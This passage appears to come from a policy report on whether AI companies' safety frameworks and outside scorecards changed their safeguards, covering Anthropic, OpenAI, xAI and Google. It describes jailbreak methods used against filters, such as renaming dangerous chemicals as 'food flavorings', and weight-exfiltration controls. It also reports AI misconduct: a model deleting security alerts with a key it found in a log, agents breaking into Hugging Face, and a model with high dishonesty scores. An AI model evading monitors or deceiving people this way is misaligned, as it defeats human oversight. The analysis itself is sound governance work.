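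Karnofsky could see these discussions, and he describes a specific and believable way a report could affect them. He also says he thinks parts of the old framework worked badly, which makes his praise for another part more credible. But he doesn't count the decisions or give an example of a change that staff abandoned because they would have had to explain it. Staff may have raised the point and then gone ahead. He also has an interest in believing that reports work, because he is the main designer of the current system of Risk Reports.

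So his account is good evidence that people at Anthropic had the report in mind when they made decisions about safeguards. It can't show how often the report changed those decisions, and it isn't evidence about Google or OpenAI. Nobody has published a count of the exemption requests that Anthropic staff refused because of the next report, but METR's embedded evaluators could make one if the company has kept the requests and the reasons for each answer.

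The lapse with the contractors' filters suggests that this pressure has limits. Either staff didn't know that the filters were off, in which case the prospect of having to explain it could not have influenced them, or they knew and still did not act for 11 months. Anthropic eventually disclosed the lapse. Compiling the August report may have helped to uncover it, but that is speculation.

A safeguard that Anthropic replaced in June 2026 is a more promising example. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, first published on 9 June, disclosed that Anthropic had made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier AI models, and that users would not be able to see this safeguard at work. Two days later Anthropic revised the card, having replaced the hidden safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, much like the safeguards in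 other sensitive areas.

Publication probably contributed to the change, because hardly anyone outside the company could have objected to a hidden restriction without first reading about it. But the list of revisions doesn't include a reason, and Anthropic may already have been working on the replacement. It is also unclear whether the new safeguard reduces risk more than the old one did. The clearest gain was for customers, who no longer had to wonder whether the model was secretly giving them worse answers.

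### How outsiders score the companies

Few people will read several 200-page documents to compare developers. Scorecards do the comparison for them, and a company that cares about its reputation may try to improve its score.

Wang and colleagues produced one of the most careful scorecards, covering the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied each to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024. They did not count press reports or leaks.

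The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got any points in that category, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

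The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models, including training data and environmental impact as well as risks. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

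The companies' average score on the index was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the two editions cover partly different companies. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes the fall as significant. A longer article with the same title from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history. Neither had shared any information about its models' risks or how it reduces them.

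The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert opinion. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. The areas included testing, governance, current harms and "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A (4 points) to F (0 points), choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

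| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Expert graders gave the top three companies their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+.

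### Why a low score may only mean silence

In the White House study, a zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept the others privately.

A company that describes in detail how it protects its model weights may help a thief, so it has a good reason to say little. Meta had fewer such secrets to protect because it let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, were not mainly frontier model developers. Apple came last partly because it signed in July 2024, only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

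Companies can also make evidence hard to find without meaning to. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed hundreds of documents, complain that companies often remove old pages or bury important ones deep in their websites. But companies sometimes withhold information deliberately. The researchers think most companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits, and a company that has done nothing has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

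In the Future of Life Institute's table, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Not answering probably lowered the other four companies' scores, partly because answering is one of the 37 indicators. But companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer questions about them. Z.ai answered and scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so answering alone can't add much to a score.

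xAI answered the institute's questions in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The index reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, which could mean that the company has no such team or that it has one and didn't mention it.

The institute also uses independent safety benchmarks, which don't depend on what companies choose to disclose because researchers can run them on any model they have access to. It urges Mistral to improve its weak results on them. A low score on these benchmarks is better evidence of a real problem than a missing document is.

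High scores need similar caution. A company can earn a point in the White House study by describing a practice well, and the researchers could not check whether the practice worked. OpenAI's 83% shows that it documented most of what it had promised, much more than Apple did, but the score does not measure how safe OpenAI's models are.

### Have companies changed anything to raise their scores?

Developers have disclosed more. For the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, the researchers asked them to submit reports, and each developer released previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Some of it might have come out anyway, but the amount released in a single exercise suggests that the request made a difference.

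The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted, since the average score was lower in 2025. It was also an improvement in disclosure, and a company can disclose more without changing its models. For example, it can earn a point by publishing how much computing it used to train a model.

Evidence that scores have changed safeguards is much weaker. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But four other developers also expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The law is a more likely explanation for these changes than the index, especially since xAI was one of the four and still fell three places. There is no clear public case of a company adding a safeguard or postponing a release to get a better score.

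Customers may have more influence than researchers over what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent. They earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing. Business customers often need this information for their own legal and security checks, and can switch suppliers if they don't get it. However, the index included only four such companies, and they may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to their customers.

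The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's index could provide a better test, because the summer report included specific recommendations for each company. For instance, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff start using it widely. If OpenAI did that without a new law requiring it, the index would be one plausible reason.

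## Internal rules that made companies add safeguards

A company's own safety framework can change its safeguards more than a score from an outside group can, because staff know in advance which test results will mean more work for them. The best-documented case is from May 2025, when Anthropic added new misuse filters and security controls for Claude Opus 4.

### How a framework gets from a danger to a decision

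Anthropic's framework at the time was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Its treatment of weapons had five working parts.

1. The danger was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. A model reached the capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
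3. Staff first checked whether a new model was much more capable than the last one they had fully tested. If it was, they ran a full assessment, ideally within about a month, using versions without the safety training that might hide an ability.
4. A model at the threshold needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights.
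5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was below the threshold and, if it wasn't, whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board before going ahead.

Under this framework, Anthropic had to treat a model as having reached the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. This matters in practice because tests for dangerous abilities rarely give a clear answer.

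OpenAI and Google follow much the same steps. The table compares their 2025 frameworks with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Step | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, more tentatively |
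| Thresholds | Four, including two for weapons | "High" and "Critical" for each danger | "Critical capability levels", with early-warning levels below them |
| Tests | Evidence on all public models in each Risk Report, with extra analysis of much more capable ones | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Repeated when an update makes a model materially better |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons; mostly plans and goals for the rest | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | A written case that the risk is acceptable, before release |
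| Sign-off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A governance body inside the company |

Anthropic's version now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer contains the commitment to pause. But Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025.

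### What the tests could not rule out

The question of whether Anthropic needed those protections had come up with its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that senior safety staff sent Dario Amodei a Slack message in mid-February 2025, days before the model's release. They were concerned that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create a bioweapon.

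Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its ordinary protections after concluding that the model was far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after the launch the company decided to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. The staff's warning may have contributed to that decision.

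Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. These results did not show that a novice could build a weapon with its help. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", though the company was not claiming to know it was risky.

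Better tests have not settled how much risk the models pose. In controlled trials, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well. It later supported a large trial in a laboratory. In a February review of its framework, Anthropic (2026) still considered the evidence ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. By the time a longer study was finished, more powerful models were available. If the framework had required proof of danger first, Anthropic might still not have had to add safeguards.

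### What Anthropic added, and what it cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and stop a reply that would help with a weapon. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. At first they covered only biological weapons.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work every time. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a trick that extracts only one answer is much less useful. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes slower, more powerful classifiers that look for attacks afterwards, contractors who search black markets for jailbreaks, and rewards of up to $26,000 for outsiders who report one. Customers with a legitimate need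 can apply for an exemption.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

Anthropic has not published the total cost of its ASL-3 safeguards, but says it introduced them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". When the safeguards went live, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range Anthropic had expected in its framework. It doesn't say how many of them it would have hired anyway.

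Cost also influenced how much protection Anthropic thought its framework required. The ASL-3 standard called for a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic took this to mean placing significant obstacles along the most likely routes to a weapon. It rejected stricter readings partly because they could require measures with costs disproportionate to their benefits. Anthropic's reading is defensible, but the company interpreted the standard itself and would have had to pay for a stricter reading.

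### How the filters became cheaper

The classifiers are the only safeguard with detailed public figures on added computing and refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early research version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a new system, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the new system's extra computing at about 1%.

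| | Research version, January 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals by the filter | 0.38% of traffic | 0.05% of traffic |
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |
| Extra cost if running the model alone costs $100 million | $23.7 million | About $1 million |

Much of the saving in computation came from checking traffic in two stages. A very simple classifier reads the internal activity Claude already produces as it writes a reply, which adds almost no computation. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In an intermediate design, about 10% of traffic needed the second check.

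The new system also reads the reply together with the question. Attackers had got past the old one by, for example, telling Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless by itself. Reading both together roughly halved the rate at which paid attackers found serious weaknesses, but took about 50% more computation than the old method. The two-stage design and other changes then cut that computation by a factor of more than 40. Applied to the original overhead of 23.7%, the increase and the later cut give about 0.9%, close to the 1% that Anthropic announced.

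The filters make attacks much harder, though not impossible. In automated tests, the 2025 research version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while Claude without it blocked 14%. In a separate public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Attackers later spent more than 1,700 hours on the 2026 system, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

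None of these figures exactly describes the system customers used in May 2025. That system had smaller classifiers than the research versions and was designed to wrongly refuse fewer requests, so it may have been easier to break. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says only that the extra computing was "moderate". There is also no public estimate of how many real attempts to build a weapon the filters have stopped, and there may have been very few attempts.

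The fall in the extra computing that classifiers need matters for Karnofsky's idea of measuring safety rules by the risk they remove per unit of business pain. A company that judged classifiers by their 2025 overhead would have overestimated the long-run overhead more than twentyfold. Some safeguards probably look burdensome mainly because nobody has yet had a reason to make them more efficient.

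### Did the rule cause the change?

Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to these jailbreaks without something very much like its framework. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the framework.

He thinks cooperation between departments mattered even more. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them running cheaply, while other staff dealt with complaints, exemptions and partner companies. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. He thinks that without a declared company goal, only some of them would have helped, and the defences would have been weak because so many things had to go right. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate them.

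Karnofsky wrote this in 2026 while defending a new framework that he had designed, so it is useful to check his account against documents from before the launch. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for meeting the ASL-3 standard. The plan listed real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, exemptions for trusted users and rapid repairs, all of which appeared seven months later. Sharma and colleagues also said in January 2025 that they had done their research as part of the commitments in Anthropic's framework at the time. The company had therefore written down the safeguards it would need, and started preparing them, well before it tested Opus 4.

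Commercial motives explain Anthropic's safeguards less well than its framework does. Customers rarely ask for a model that refuses more questions, and the biologists among them had reason to complain. Customer demand better explains why Anthropic later reduced the computing needed, since Cunningham and colleagues say the first system's computing needs and refusals limited its practical use. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could have led Anthropic to build some kind of filter, but a company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably have started with more common harms, such as fraud. The first live classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the dangers named in the framework.

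The effect of the rule is much harder to separate from the convictions of Anthropic's staff. People who worried about biological weapons helped write the framework, and the Slack message to Amodei suggests that senior staff would have raised the danger anyway. They might have persuaded the company to build filters even without a formal threshold. Still, Karnofsky's point about busy departments is convincing, because a few committed researchers who invent a classifier need other departments to help put it into every product.

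The old pause commitment, which Williams and Freund describe as covering both development and deployment, may have helped persuade those departments. It gave a product team that wanted to launch Opus 4 on schedule a good reason to help finish the filters. Karnofsky thinks the threat of a pause mattered less than the knowledge that leaders had publicly backed the goal. If he is right, the framework should keep most of its influence now that the commitment is gone, though he concedes that this is an open question.

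Without the framework, Anthropic would probably still have introduced some protection against biological misuse, but probably nothing as thorough as ASL-3 by May 2025. The framework therefore probably changed Anthropic's decision about safeguards. There is no sign that it changed the launch date, though Anthropic may have avoided a delay by preparing early.

### Similar decisions at OpenAI and Google

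OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons of mass destruction, at which Google's framework calls for a response plan.

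Three companies with similar rules reacted to similar uncertainty within about ten weeks, as one would expect if the rules mattered. But the companies also watch one another, and once Anthropic had released a model with these filters, its rivals would have found it awkward to launch one without them. Nobody at OpenAI or Google appears to have published an inside account like Karnofsky's, so it is harder to tell what their frameworks contributed. Even for GPT-6 Astra, which reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI attributes the new monitoring system to its own experience of using the model.

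Anthropic says its framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic may well have had some influence, but METR and the British government were also encouraging such frameworks in 2023.

### Mixed results for security

Karnofsky is less sure that the framework improved security. He says it led to a concerted effort across the company and helped Anthropic build its ability to do security work faster. But much of that effort went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

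These limits on outgoing data rely on the enormous size of a large model's weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who had broken into the system would need about 100 days to copy everything, which would give the company time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them.

Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, though he worries that the focus on model weights displaced more routine security work. A company that focuses on one kind of theft may protect customer data or employees' laptops less well. But Anthropic says that building the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. Nobody has published a measure of Anthropic's overall security before and after the change, so it isn't possible to tell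 which effect was larger.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. On 14 May 2025, days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company probably satisfies the looser one even without limits on outgoing data. If so, the final wording may not have required those limits, which were the framework's most distinctive effect on security.

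### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a rule pushes a company most when its target is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a target, but the security standard was either too easy or too hard, depending on how staff interpreted it.

The next level, ASL-4, had a different problem. Staff generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from government-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to manage that without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the threshold was still far away.

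Karnofsky says the impossible target also put pressure on the tests. A finding that a model had reached the threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so the company had an enormous incentive to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. This is his best argument for realistic targets, since a framework is of little use if the people running the tests can't give an honest answer without risking serious harm to the company.

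Anthropic's current framework includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which the company reports its progress. Before setting each goal, staff asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was feasible. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched some unconventional security research projects and completed an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but neither shows that the models have become harder to steal or misuse. Companies that choose achievable goals can easily choose ones that are merely convenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell the difference.

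The classifiers don't fit Karnofsky's argument well. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company set its goal by asking what would make the risk low, without knowing whether it could meet that goal. The first prototype refused far too many requests to be practical, and Anthropic only later found that the goal was largely achievable. If it had asked its engineers in 2023 what was achievable, it might have settled for much less.

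A target based on what staff can manage also doesn't show when a model is too dangerous to release, so a company needs a separate limit based on risk. Anthropic's framework still describes such limits, but as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

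## Internal rules that were reinterpreted, ignored or rewritten

In May 2025, Anthropic followed its rule on biological weapons, which required building filters the company could afford. Over the next nine months, three developers faced rules that were harder to follow. xAI released a model that violated the company's rule, OpenAI interpreted its rule narrowly, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

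### OpenAI's missing safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists capability thresholds for each danger, the harm that could follow and the safeguards the company must then have. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and guard against misuse before releasing it to customers. It must also guard against misalignment before its own staff use the model on a large scale, because a model that hacks well could break through the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control it.

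On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution because the model had passed the warning levels on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. But OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of the model inside the company would not be adequate for a formal report on misalignment safeguards. The monitoring checked activity only afterwards, so it could not stop the model from doing harm.

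OpenAI added a note to the card saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a complete cyberattack without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

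The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and so violating a new California law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

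The words "in conjunction with" appear in the harm column of OpenAI's table, but the safeguards column has no such condition. At least one reader had taken the rule as written long before the dispute. In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

A separate entry on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI some support. It calls for a misalignment report whenever a model has High capability in any category. Taken literally, that would have required a report for every model OpenAI had treated as High for biology since July 2025. The entry makes more sense if it applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy.

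However, the framework also lists arguments that OpenAI can make in a misalignment report, including that the model cannot act autonomously. If OpenAI is meant to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report, that lack is a poor reason for not writing one. Demonstrating this would also have been difficult, since OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

The indirect evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, deleted them using a key it had found in a log, and finished the task. US government testers found it was still making progress after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular.

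The critics' stricter reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is possible. Following the stricter reading might not have delayed the public launch, because the rule concerned use inside the company, but OpenAI might have had to limit its own staff's use of the model until the monitoring improved.

OpenAI improved the monitoring only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. That is a lot of computing, and a plausible reason for a company to prefer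 a narrow reading of a rule that might require something similar.

OpenAI tested its safeguards against the July incident and concluded that those on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The weakness was inside the company, where the disputed rule also applied. But the rule covers large-scale use by staff, and the break-in happened during a test, so a stricter reading of the rule in February might not have prevented it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's approach to internal use.

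### A threshold with no standard behind it

Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved in the July break-in seemed to have reached the same framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them in the 2025 version, where it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

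On 7 August OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. The company had already paused some training after the break-in, and it let other work continue under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

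Those safeguards were much stronger than the ones on earlier models. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, for instance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release, and writing the rule in advance should have prevented that.

### xAI's coding model

xAI's August 2025 framework contained an unusually clear rule. To be fit for release, a model needed "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", in the wording that *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes. MASK is a test of whether a model contradicts its own apparent beliefs. xAI counts the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

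xAI had promised a framework at the Seoul summit. According to Gallagher, it published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months after its deadline. A week after that, it released Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Out of 1,000 questions, the rule would have allowed it to lie on at most 499, and it lied on about 719.

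In the card, xAI said that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not pose "serious concerns". Gallagher's summary of this defence is more specific: that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The card does not mention the 50% limit or an exemption from it. Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

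xAI also suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate, because it taught the model to answer any request without a clear intent to do something prohibited. That may be true, but it only explains the score.

Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when the model works as an agent, as this one was meant to. The commentary that quotes the rule objects instead that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If both are right, xAI broke its rule, but keeping it might not have made anyone much safer. The precise number at least made the breach easy to find by comparing two short passages, whereas the argument over OpenAI's rule depends on how several tables fit together.

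Later xAI models scored closer to the limit. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* puts Grok 4 Fast at 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, so whether that model passed depends on which setting counts. The two scores just under 50% might mean that xAI had started working to meet its rule, which would be a changed decision, or that it had trained its models to do well on this particular test. Two scores are too few to tell, and they may be a coincidence.

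At the end of 2025 xAI published a new document, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), to comply with the California law. The framework still includes numerical thresholds.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic used to describe its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, who quote this wording, note that it no longer appears in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

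The promise had always had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened over time. OpenAI has one too.

| Framework | What the company promised | How rivals' behaviour could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | To pause if the required safeguards were not ready | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
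| Anthropic, version 2 (until February 2026) | The same | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | To keep its existing safeguards and publish its plans and risk assessments | It will adopt some stronger safeguards if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead |
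| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Not to release a High model, or go on developing a Critical one, without adequate safeguards | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |

Under version 2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and would have had to justify lowering them, whereas now it starts from less demanding ones and adds to them if conditions allow. The company might act the same way under either version, but version 2 would have required it to say publicly that it was using the escape clause, and why.

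Anthropic also weakened other promises. It now treats protecting model weights against government-backed thieves only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had promised that when a model reached that threshold, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for automated research is higher, at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic no longer promises to write such a case when a model reaches it.

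In return, the company introduced its Risk Reports and its roadmap of safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own, provided the cost is similar. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.4 without restoring the pause commitment. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to keep its remaining promises.

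### The case for dropping it

The main reason Anthropic gave was that rivals would not follow, and it added that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic had also expected governments to help. When it wrote the first version in 2023, it thought no company could meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped the danger would be obvious to everyone by then. But its tests gave unclear results, which made it harder to persuade others to act, and American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights, which Anthropic might have needed, "currently not possible", and thinks reaching it will probably take help from national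 security agencies.

The company says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because outsiders would have found a weakened definition much harder to notice than a missing promise.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two critics whom Gallagher quotes, predicted something like this in July 2024. They wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", and expected investors and suppliers of computing power to refuse to support a company whose safety rules limited its returns. Anthropic's own explanation is about influence more than profit, but it also implies that a company that has to stay near the front can't keep a promise that would make it fall behind.

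### GovAI's verdict and the loss of trust

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Under the old rules, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted a lot of attention and perhaps government action, while a pause would have been a convincing sign that the company thought the danger was serious. They don't expect the same effect from a published report that admits to an unacceptable risk but defends the release.

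But they had never thought a pause very likely, and they think Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the risk even if they added a lot. Or it could do what it did and explain itself openly, which they consider the best choice.

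This list leaves out some intermediate options, such as a promise to pause for a fixed number of weeks while outsiders examined the model. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also think a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

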